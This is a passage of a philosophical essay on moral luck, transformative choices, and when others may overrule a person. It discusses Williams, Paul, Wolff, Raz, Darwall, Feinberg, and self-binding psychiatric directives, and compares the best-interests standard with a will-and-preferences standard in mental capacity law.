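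Williams's own reply concerned *agent-regret*, the special regret people feel about what they themselves have done. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander doesn't, and we would think less of him if he shrugged and said he had driven carefully. Williams thought that a theory on which only the evidence at the time matters can't make sense of this. The Encyclopedia answers that a driver can almost never be sure he did everything possible, so it is rational for him to wonder whether he was at fault. That probably explains part of his distress, but he would surely still feel terrible if an inquiry proved that nobody could have stopped in time. Even so, his distress shows only that what he caused matters to him, not that he was unjustified in driving to work.

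The distinction between the two kinds of failure gives a better reply to the dilemma. If all the facts counted, drowning on the way would count against Gauguin's decision as much as a lack of talent would. If only the evidence counted, neither would. Williams holds that the lack of talent counts and the drowning doesn't, so his view is not the trivial one. His view also fits how people often talk. Someone whose restaurant closed because of a flood says she never got her chance, while someone whose customers disliked the food may say she was wrong to think she could cook for a living.

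A critic can accommodate this by counting only facts that already held when the agent decided, such as whether Gauguin had the gift. His success would then show that he had been right all along. This makes Williams's view much less odd, since later events don't have to justify the choice. But it leaves out Williams's claim that success changes the point of view from which Gauguin judges his choice.

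In *Luck and Identity*, Dan-Cohen (2008) tries to explain why the change matters. He thinks people partly become who they are through the lives they lead, and that painting came to define Gauguin. A successful Gauguin can't coherently regret having become a painter, because he would be wishing he were somebody else. If he fails, painting never comes to define him, and he can regret having pursued it. But Dan-Cohen denies that this gives Gauguin any justification, because being unable to regret something isn't the same as approving of it.

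Lang notes that R. Jay Wallace uses a case of Derek Parfit's to argue that a lack of regret may be a poor guide to whether a decision was justified. A fourteen-year-old girl has a child whose early life is hard because the mother is so young. Years later she loves the child and can't wish that she had waited, since she would then have had a different child or none. Having a baby at fourteen may still have been a bad decision. Lang adds the case of a Gauguin who paints badly for years, regrets it, and eventually comes to feel that the search for greatness was worthwhile in itself. His change of heart is suspiciously convenient, even if it is sincere.

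So whether Gauguin decided reasonably seems to depend only on the evidence he had. People also care about being able to look back on their lives without thinking they wasted them, and that depends partly on how their projects turn out. Williams was right that nobody can guarantee this in advance by deciding carefully, but he may not have needed to call it justification.

### Choices that change the chooser

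Gauguin knows fairly well what he wants but not whether he will get it. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns people who can't know in advance how much they would value an outcome if they got it. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. Having a first child is often both. In another of Paul's examples, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that they love it, but they are vampires now, and you can't tell beforehand whether you would agree with them.

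The usual way to choose rationally is to ask how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Paul argues that someone facing a transformative choice can't do this by imagining what each outcome would be like for her, because she can't imagine one of them accurately. Even if she could, she wouldn't know whether to go by the preferences she has now or the ones she would have afterwards. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking if she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become, regardless of whether she would enjoy it.

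Running a restaurant might change Ines in this way. She now resents employers who take away people's free Sundays. After five years of paying rent and wages, she might be annoyed when her own staff ask for Sundays off. If she foresees this, it seems she should consider whether she would have good grounds for the change, rather than count it in the restaurant's favour that she would no longer mind. She might learn that some Sunday work is unavoidable, or she might merely get used to having the power. Her future approval alone wouldn't show which had happened, for the same reason that a want she had adapted to her circumstances wouldn't show whether those circumstances were good.

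Some critics of Paul reply that people can learn a good deal about a new life without having lived it. Ines can ask several restaurant owners how they feel about their work, and what other people report is often a better guide than her own imagination, which tends to exaggerate how strongly she will feel. Paul can answer that if Ines goes by the average report, she lets strangers decide for her, and their values may differ from hers. Ines can avoid this by asking the owners what they gave up and whether they still see their friends, and then judging for herself how much these things matter to her. She still won't know what it is like to be one of them, but she will know more about what she is gambling on.

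Paul's argument also gives others less reason to think they could choose better for Ines. If she can't know how she would value her life as a restaurant owner, the support worker probably can't either. He may know more than she does about local rents, but he can't tell her whether she ought to want to become the sort of person that owning a restaurant would make her.

### Whose losses are at stake

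Even if Gauguin had excellent evidence of his talent, he was gambling with his family's welfare as well as his own. Mill held that each person is sovereign over himself, and a man who ruins his own health or spends his own savings to paint may be acting within that authority. But Gauguin's wife and children didn't agree to be left in poverty, and the children couldn't have agreed to it.

Williams didn't deny that Gauguin's family had a complaint. As Lang points out, he thought they could go on complaining even if Gauguin succeeded. Lang then asks what success is supposed to do for Gauguin if it gives his family no reason to stop. It may help him live with what he did, but someone can be at peace with a decision he had no right to make. Dan-Cohen makes a related objection to the idea that Gauguin needn't regret leaving because art mattered so much to him. Anyone who holds this view assumes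 that Gauguin's interest in art outweighs the interests of the people he injured, which is what they dispute.

Suppose a man takes his flatmate's rent money without asking, bets it on a horse, wins, and puts the money back before anyone notices. The flatmate has lost nothing, and he is much less angry than he would have been if the horse had lost. But he can still complain that the money wasn't the man's to bet. Winning spared the flatmate a loss, but it didn't give the man the authority to bet the money. Gauguin's family are worse off than the flatmate, because his success doesn't return the years they spent in poverty. People who admire the paintings have gained from his leaving, but they can't forgive him on the family's behalf.

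People may take some risks that could leave others worse off. If Ines leaves her job to open a restaurant, her employer loses a good housekeeper, but he has no claim on her staying as long as she gives proper notice, so she doesn't need his permission. If she has promised to pay for her mother's medicine, though, her mother has a claim on that money. Ines can risk her own savings, but she shouldn't risk the money for the medicine. Gauguin could likewise have reduced his family's complaint by providing for them before he left, though his children would still have lost the father they lived with.

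Ines could also ask her mother to share the risk. Her mother might gladly go without a new roof so the restaurant can open sooner, and then part of the gamble would be hers too. But her mother depends on Ines and may say yes because she is afraid of being a burden. Ines would learn more from the answer if she first set aside enough money for the medicine, so that her mother could refuse without losing anything she needs.

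### Bets made for want of anything safer

Gauguin could have stayed at home, but many people take large risks because they have no safe option, and it isn't obvious that such a gamble is their own. Suppose Ines could open a restaurant with a 30 per cent chance of success, and that success would be worth 20 to her and failure nothing. The gamble is worth 6, so if she can keep a steady job worth 8, she should. If a new visa rule abolishes that job and the best one left is worth only 4, the restaurant becomes her best option. Her wants and her attitude to risk haven't changed, so anyone who calls her daring or reckless for choosing it has misunderstood her.

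The decision is still hers, just as the hounded woman on Raz's island keeps the authority to choose how to escape. She may also gamble for reasons of her own. If her two bad options are running a restaurant and working on a fishing boat, and she chooses the restaurant because she has wanted one for years, the visa rule explains why she had to gamble but not why she chose the restaurant.

One way to judge how much of a bet is the agent's own is to ask which parts she would keep if she had a safer option. Ines might still open a restaurant, but she wouldn't put in her last savings or borrow at 40 per cent interest. The project is then her own in a way that its terms are not. If someone selling a kidney to pay a debt would drop the whole idea once somebody else paid it, no part of the bet is her own in this sense.

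This affects what others can fairly say to Ines if she loses. People often tell someone who knowingly took a risk that she has nobody else to blame. That may be fair to Gauguin if he turns out to be a mediocre painter, but it is unfair to Ines if the government or her employer took away the safer options, because she only preferred the gamble to what they had left her. If her restaurant closes because the food was poor, she may have to admit that she was wrong about her cooking, but she can still complain that she should never have needed to borrow at 40 per cent to find out.

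## When someone else may overrule the agent

Ines is about to borrow at 40 per cent interest for her restaurant, and the agency's staff think the loan will ruin her. They could tell her so, order her not to sign as if she had a duty to obey them, or hide her passport, which would prevent the loan without requiring her obedience. To advise her, they need only evidential authority, but ordering her and hiding her passport each need a separate justification.

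### Wolff's case against obeying anyone

Robert Paul Wolff thought nobody had a right to give such an order. *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (Wolff, 1970) defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. A thief with a gun has power over his victim but no authority. Wolff also distinguishes obeying a command from being persuaded by it. If the agency explains that the interest will use up her takings, and Ines refuses the loan because she sees that this is true, she is acting on an argument that any friend could have given her. She obeys only if she refuses *because* the agency told her to.

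Wolff argues that people who can choose and reason have a duty to take responsibility for what they do. They must find out what they ought to do and make the final decision themselves. They may learn from others by checking their reasoning, as mathematicians check each other's proofs, but not by taking their word for it, as people do with an explorer's account of places they can't see. A responsible passenger on a sinking ship may do what the captain says because confusion would be dangerous, but she would do the same if another passenger had started giving orders and everyone was following him. Someone who really obeys treats another person's decision as final, and so fails in her duty. Wolff concludes that anarchism is the only political doctrine consistent with autonomy, although there are often good reasons to do what the law requires.

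Wolff concedes that he forfeits his autonomy about his health when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, and that this is sometimes reasonable. But then other considerations can outweigh the duty to decide for oneself, and Wolff needs to explain why deferring to a doctor can be reasonable when deferring to a government or support agency never is.

Wolff thought he was following Kant, but Marcus Singer's *Reconstructing the Groundwork* (1983) argues that Wolff misread Kant. On Singer's reading, a person can be morally autonomous while politically subject to someone else's will. The laws that bind her are those a perfectly rational being would accept, whether or not she has accepted them. Singer adds that an agreement can bind people only if an earlier standard makes agreements binding, and that people can't have created that standard by agreeing to it.

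Singer seems right about Kant, but Wolff's argument doesn't need Kant's support, only the claim that a responsible adult must make her own final decisions. Ward says in *Never Trust a Wolff?* that Wolff later parted from Kant and held that moral obligations come from commitments people freely make to each other. Critics asked how he could accept even those commitments. If a promise to obey the state gives up a person's autonomy, so does a promise to meet a friend this afternoon, since she may think at the time that she has something better to do. Ward answers that a promise to a friend has understood limits, while a promise to obey the law is open-ended. That is a good answer about the state, but it allows Ines to give the agency some authority, for example by agreeing that its decision on contracts she is offered this month will be final.

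### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz tried to show that a person can have authority over Ines even without such an agreement. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, points out that Raz accepted the moral importance Wolff gave to autonomy but argued that it was compatible with authority. Raz did agree with other anarchists that there is no general obligation to obey the law. He saw authority as a service to the people subject to it. According to his *normal justification thesis*, the normal way to show that someone has authority over Ines is to show that she would probably act better on the reasons she already has if she treated that person's directives as binding than if she tried to follow those reasons directly.

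To use invented figures, suppose Ines is offered 20 unsafe contracts over the years. She would spot 12 of them on her own, but would avoid 17 if she followed the agency. Suppose also that she and the agency would wrongly reject the same number of safe contracts. The comparison needs this assumption because an agency that rejected every contract would catch all 20 unsafe ones.

Raz holds that a binding directive is a *pre-emptive* reason, which replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of adding to them. The figures show why this could make sense. If Ines follows the agency's warnings only when she agrees with them, she is still relying on her own judgement and is back to 12. To benefit from the agency's judgement, she has to refuse some contracts that look fine to her.

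She may still know things the agency doesn't. Suppose the agency would spot 17 unsafe contracts and she would spot 12, 11 of which are among the agency's. She alone would spot the other, because she has heard about that employer from his last cook. If she refuses every contract that either of them thinks unsafe, she avoids 18 unsafe ones, though she probably turns down more safe ones too. So she could be required to refuse the contracts the agency warns against and still be free to refuse ones it approves.

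In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz also set out an *independence condition*, which limits the thesis to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without an authority's help. Few people would mind having an expert check the notice period in a contract. But suppose the agency could also predict whether Ines would later be content with a given life, and was right about 17 of 20 possible lives while she was right about only 12. She would have good reason to ask for its predictions, but it wouldn't follow that the agency had the authority to tell her to become a nurse, any more than a matchmaker with an excellent record would have the authority to tell her whom to marry. Mill's argument that people should live in their own way explains why.

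Many decisions fall under both headings. A contract may be unsafe because it requires Ines to live where she works, but she might also prefer to live that way. The agency could reasonably have the last word on whether the contract lets the employer lock her out without notice, but not on whether company in the evenings is worth losing some privacy.

Gur argues that even if Raz's account works, it doesn't remove the tension between authority and autonomy, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. When Ines follows the agency, for example, she becomes better at avoiding jobs that would wreck her plans, but she also stops making some decisions an adult would normally make.

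### Better results and the right to command

Stephen Darwall doubts that better results can create a right to be obeyed. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) discusses his counterexample, in which Darwall would manage his retirement savings better if he followed a financial expert's directives. Darwall stipulates that he has no sufficient reason to prefer choosing for himself, so the independence condition seems to be met. Yet the expert has no right to his obedience, and he wouldn't wrong her by spending the money on a car, though it might be foolish.

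In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall says that the benefits of treating someone's instructions as orders are the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority. A shy man might have a better time at parties if he treated his aunt's instructions as orders, and this could be a reason to do so. But it doesn't give her a right to order him to dance, because he isn't accountable to her if he sits down instead.

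In *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, Raz (2010) agreed that the expert has no practical authority but denied that this was a counterexample. As McBride reconstructs the reply, the thesis requires the authority to know better than the subject what the subject should do. Once the expert has named a pension fund and Darwall believes her, he knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so the thesis no longer applies. She has only what Raz calls epistemic authority, which is evidential authority in the sense used here. McBride also reads the reply as requiring that the subject be *able to know* that the other person knows better.

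In the case of the 20 contracts, once Ines believes the agency's warning that a contract is unsafe, she knows what the agency knows about whether to sign. So the agency's 17 against her 12 is a strong reason for her to believe the agency, but on Raz's own reply it gives the agency no right to command her.

The reply assumes that Ines lacks only knowledge. She could believe that a contract is unsafe and still sign it because the recruiter is charming and she is tired. If she would resist him only by treating the agency's warnings as orders, she would still do better obeying the agency even after learning everything it knows. Darwall could use this version of his example, which would be harder for Raz to answer and seems no more likely than the original to give the agency a right to be obeyed.

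Raz is more convincing about coordination, where a directive changes what people have reason to do. Forty housekeepers might agree that they need a common day off to meet, and have no reason to prefer Sunday to Monday. If the agency announces Sunday, each gains a reason to ask for Sunday. A housekeeper who still insists on Monday may well wrong somebody. But Darwall could say that she wrongs the other 39, who have arranged their week around a common plan, and that the agency's announcement matters because of what the housekeepers owe each other.

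### Soft and hard paternalism

Even a right to command would not by itself be a right to use force, and paternalists often want to interfere without claiming a right to be obeyed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, autonomy is a barrier to unchecked paternalism. Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) distinguishes two positions on when interference is permissible. *Soft paternalism* permits interference with a person's dangerous conduct only when the conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or when a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. *Hard paternalism* also permits interference with voluntary, informed choices.

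Mill gave the standard example of justified interference in *On Liberty*. A man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. An officer may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he still wants to cross once he knows the danger, a soft paternalist has to let him go, but a hard paternalist may still stop him. Feinberg doubted that soft paternalism was really paternalism, since it protects people from things they haven't chosen. He also thought that the greater or less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice must be to deserve protection from interference.

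Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that common errors of reasoning lead people to choose poor means to their own ends, so the state may sometimes stop them, for instance by banning cigarettes, if this does more good than harm. She wants the state to promote what people themselves care about, so a smoker who wants a long life and keeps putting off quitting might agree with her. But a ban would also apply to someone who has considered the risk and prefers to smoke.

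A ban on loans at 40 per cent would have the same drawback. It might protect many borrowers who don't understand compound interest, but Ines does understand it, and if no bank will lend to a woman with her visa, the ban takes away her best option. Lawmakers could defend it without paternalism, as a way to stop lenders from exploiting people, but she would still lose the restaurant.

Whether soft paternalism is safer for people like Ines depends on what counts as voluntary. Feinberg held that coercion, like ignorance and disturbed judgement, makes a choice less voluntary. Someone could conclude that others may interfere with choices made under threat, and then the people with the worst options would lose the right to choose among them. Others could overrule the traveller who hands over her purse, even though she has chosen well.

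That conclusion doesn't follow. When the officer pulls the man back from the bridge, he helps him stay out of the water, which is what the man wants. Making the traveller keep her purse wouldn't help her, so a rescuer should instead remove the highwayman's threat if he can. As with the wants Enoch discusses, the lack of one objection to interfering isn't a reason to interfere.

People who choose out of ignorance can also usually be informed rather than overruled. If Ines won't leave because her employer has told her that workers who leave go to prison, the agency can tell her what the law says. Its staff would have an argument for stopping her by force only if she were about to do something irreversible before they could explain. If a soft paternalist hears her make the same choice after the explanation and still calls it involuntary only because he dislikes it, he has become a hard paternalist.

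### When the person who overrules has something to gain

Ines's employer may also claim that he overrules her for her own good. He says he keeps her passport because thieves work the bus station, and locks the front door at ten because the streets are dangerous. Both dangers might be real, and he might know the area better than she does.

But he benefits if she can't leave, so his warnings are weaker evidence for her. Even if some are sincere and correct, she can't easily tell them from those that only serve to keep her working in his kitchen. On Raz's account, this matters for authority as well as for belief, because he has authority over her only if she can know that he judges better. An adviser with the same information but nothing to gain could have authority over her even if the employer did not.

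The employer may also have created the danger himself. Being out at night without papers is risky for Ines partly because he has her papers. If making it unsafe for her to be free gave him a right to control her, he would have a reason to make it unsafe. The natural requirement is that he return her passport, and then he can tell her about the bus station.

But someone who has caused a danger still has some right to intervene. A motorist who knocks a cyclist unconscious ought to drag him out of the road to the pavement without waiting for permission. Unlike the employer, the motorist gains no lasting control, can't ask the person he is moving, and is doing what any passer-by should do.

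Governments are harder to judge. The state that ties Ines's visa to her job might also send inspectors to remove housekeepers from abusive homes. An inspector may be right that a house is dangerous, but a housekeeper who hides from him may not be confused about her interests, since she will lose her job if he finds her and the state will then deport her. The state could make her choice much easier by letting her change employers. The agency has interests too, and if a donor pays it for each woman it rescues, its staff have a reason to think that women need rescuing. They may still be right about Ines, but their stake is a good reason to let somebody without one decide whether anyone may overrule her.

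### Asking in advance to be overruled

Sometimes a person wants others to overrule her later. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him when he begged to be released. A psychiatric patient can do something similar with a *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of stakeholders in Germany, she consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis, and she can't revoke the directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it. She writes it with her treatment team, and one of its members also signs it.

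Such directives avoid the problem with Ines's promise to herself, which she could cancel on her own. If Ines gives her savings to her cousin and asks her not to return them before March, the cousin has a reason to refuse when Ines calls at midnight in February. But the money is still Ines's, and if she asks for it calmly the next Sunday, her cousin should return it. A psychiatric directive is meant for a period when the patient can't make a valid decision about treatment, so a refusal in that period doesn't cancel it. Directives are so controversial because clinicians who use one too early override a patient who can still change her mind.

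Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, studied what people with bipolar disorder think of such directives. In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 respondents who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder and met the other criteria, 719 (77 per cent) thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 were neutral and 90 were against it.

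The researchers then analysed the reasons 565 of these people gave in their own words. In this group, 463 (82 per cent) endorsed the directives, 37 were ambivalent and 65 rejected them. Of those in favour, 411 said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time. One respondent, who already gives staff permission to detain them, wrote that "It gives back the power to me."

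Among the 65 who rejected the idea, 33 had practical worries, for example that they might change their minds and forget to update the document. Twenty-six objected that their thinking when ill could still be valid. One respondent enjoyed mania, got a lot done in it, and did most harm when depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for hospital treatment in both states. Another had a controlling family and was afraid of being held to a plan forever. People who had experienced compulsion weren't especially hostile to the idea. Of those in favour, 36 per cent had been detained at least once, compared with 25 per cent of those against.

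These figures may over-represent people with strong views, because only 5.61 per cent of the mailing list, counting carers, completed a questionnaire. Of the 565 who gave reasons, 492 were white British and only six described themselves as Black British or Black Caribbean, although psychiatrists in England detain Black people much more often than white people. The wording may also have affected the answers. Respondents first read that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, and were then asked whether an advance care plan should be respected even if its author no longer agrees with it, with no mention of force. At least one person who rejected the idea seems to have imagined a plan to stay at home that stopped doctors from sending a dangerously ill patient to hospital.

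The survey also has a limitation that a larger sample would not fix. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so it mainly records how people who are well regard themselves when ill. Their views are valuable because they remember earlier episodes and many are grateful that somebody stopped them. But a person who is manic and refusing treatment might answer differently, and the dispute is about how much that answer should count.

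The survey strongly supports offering such directives, since people who dislike them need not sign. It gives much less support for forcibly treating someone who never signed one.

Dutch law explicitly provides for self-binding. Under the act on compulsory mental health care that took effect in January 2020, a patient and the clinician responsible for her care can record in advance when she should receive compulsory treatment and what it may include. A judge has to authorise the treatment when the time comes, which is a useful safeguard because the clinicians who decide when that is will also be in charge of her. According to the stakeholder study, German law made advance directives binding in mental healthcare but did not explicitly provide for self-binding.

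### The earlier self and the later one

A patient with bipolar disorder usually recovers and can say whether her doctors did what she wanted, but a patient with dementia usually never recovers enough to do so. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. She leafed through mystery novels without following them, painted much the same picture every day, and loved peanut butter sandwiches. Dworkin imagined that, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening disease she caught after becoming demented. If she then got pneumonia, should doctors give her antibiotics?

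Dworkin thought they should follow the document. He distinguished *experiential interests*, or interests in enjoying things, from *critical interests*, or interests in living the kind of life one thinks good. Margo still has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. But she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. When she could, she wanted to avoid ending her life in a long, contented dementia. For Dworkin, the right to autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by their own values, so only the earlier Margo could exercise it on this question.

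Rebecca Dresser disagreed in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995). She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. People who sign such documents may also know little about dementia and expect constant misery, and they can't reconsider if they turn out not to be miserable. Dresser also took seriously the view that someone whose memories and character have changed enough may not be the same person who signed, in which case the document would let one person decide what happens to another. She thought doctors and families should attend to the patient in front of them, who enjoys her life.

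The dialysis study gives Dresser's point about knowledge some support, since healthy people badly underestimated how good their mood would be on dialysis. But a Margo who had nursed her own mother through dementia might know quite well that she could end up cheerful, and still not want her life to end that way. Dworkin's argument is strongest in her case. Even then, he asks doctors to withhold a simple cure from a woman who is enjoying herself and would not understand why, and many people would find that impossible.

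Dworkin's argument is much easier to accept for bipolar disorder. The patient who wrote the directive will be competent again in a few weeks, and if nobody carried it out, she will have to live with the debts or injuries. She can also revise the directive if the treatment was worse than she expected.

### Best interests, or will and preferences

Most people who lose the capacity to decide have left no directive. The Mental Capacity Act then requires others to act in the person's *best interests*. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. They must also involve her as far as they can and consult people who care for her. The Act doesn't rank these considerations, so others must take her wishes into account but may decide against them.

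A patient's wishes sometimes prevail even when her life is at stake. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness refused the amputation of a badly infected foot. Unlike the Broadmoor patient who had refused a similar operation, he lacked the capacity to decide. The judge visited him and concluded that it would not be in his best interests to operate against his will and take away the independence he valued.

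The UN disability convention requires respect for a person's "rights, will and preferences". The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interpreted this requirement in General Comment No. 1 (2014). It said that if considerable efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests. Gergel and colleagues report that the Committee also rejects assessments of mental capacity and calls for an end to involuntary treatment.

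The two standards often lead to the same decision. If a woman is unconscious, both would have her doctors ask her sister what she believed and how she lived. The standards differ when a person's wishes are clear but seem bad for her. Someone applying the best-interests standard may conclude that her safety matters more. The Committee would have them support her in doing what she wants, on the ground that people with disabilities have the same right as everyone else to take risks and make mistakes. People whom others have overruled all their lives have good reason to prefer this, because a relative who thinks he knows best can justify many decisions as being in their "best interests".

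The Committee's standard is less clear when a person's will and her preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed using "will" for someone's settled values and "preferences" for what she says she wants now. A woman in a manic episode may insist on giving her savings to strangers, although she has spent ten years saving for her daughter's education. Respecting her will then means overriding her preference. People who adopt Szmukler's reading can favour her will, but they then need a way to tell an episode from an ordinary change of mind, and any such test is likely to resemble an assessment of capacity.

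The Committee supports advance planning, and holds that a person should decide for herself when her plan takes effect, without anyone assessing her capacity. She could write that it applies once she has gone three nights without sleep and started giving money away. But if she writes a self-binding directive, which asks doctors to treat her even while she resists, the Committee's opposition to forced treatment seems to rule out following it. Gergel and colleagues argue that their respondents' views challenge that opposition, since most respondents regarded impaired decision-making as a real part of their illness and a reason for others to step in.

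English law has moved slowly towards giving patients' views more weight. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that decision-makers give particular weight to a person's wishes and feelings. Parliament left this out when it amended the Mental Capacity Act in 2019. The Mental Health Act 2025, which takes effect in stages, provides for advance choice documents, in which people record while well how they want to be treated if they become ill. Clinicians will have to consider these documents. A patient can use one to ask her doctors to step in early, but it can't make her future detention lawful, so they will still need a separate legal power to detain her.
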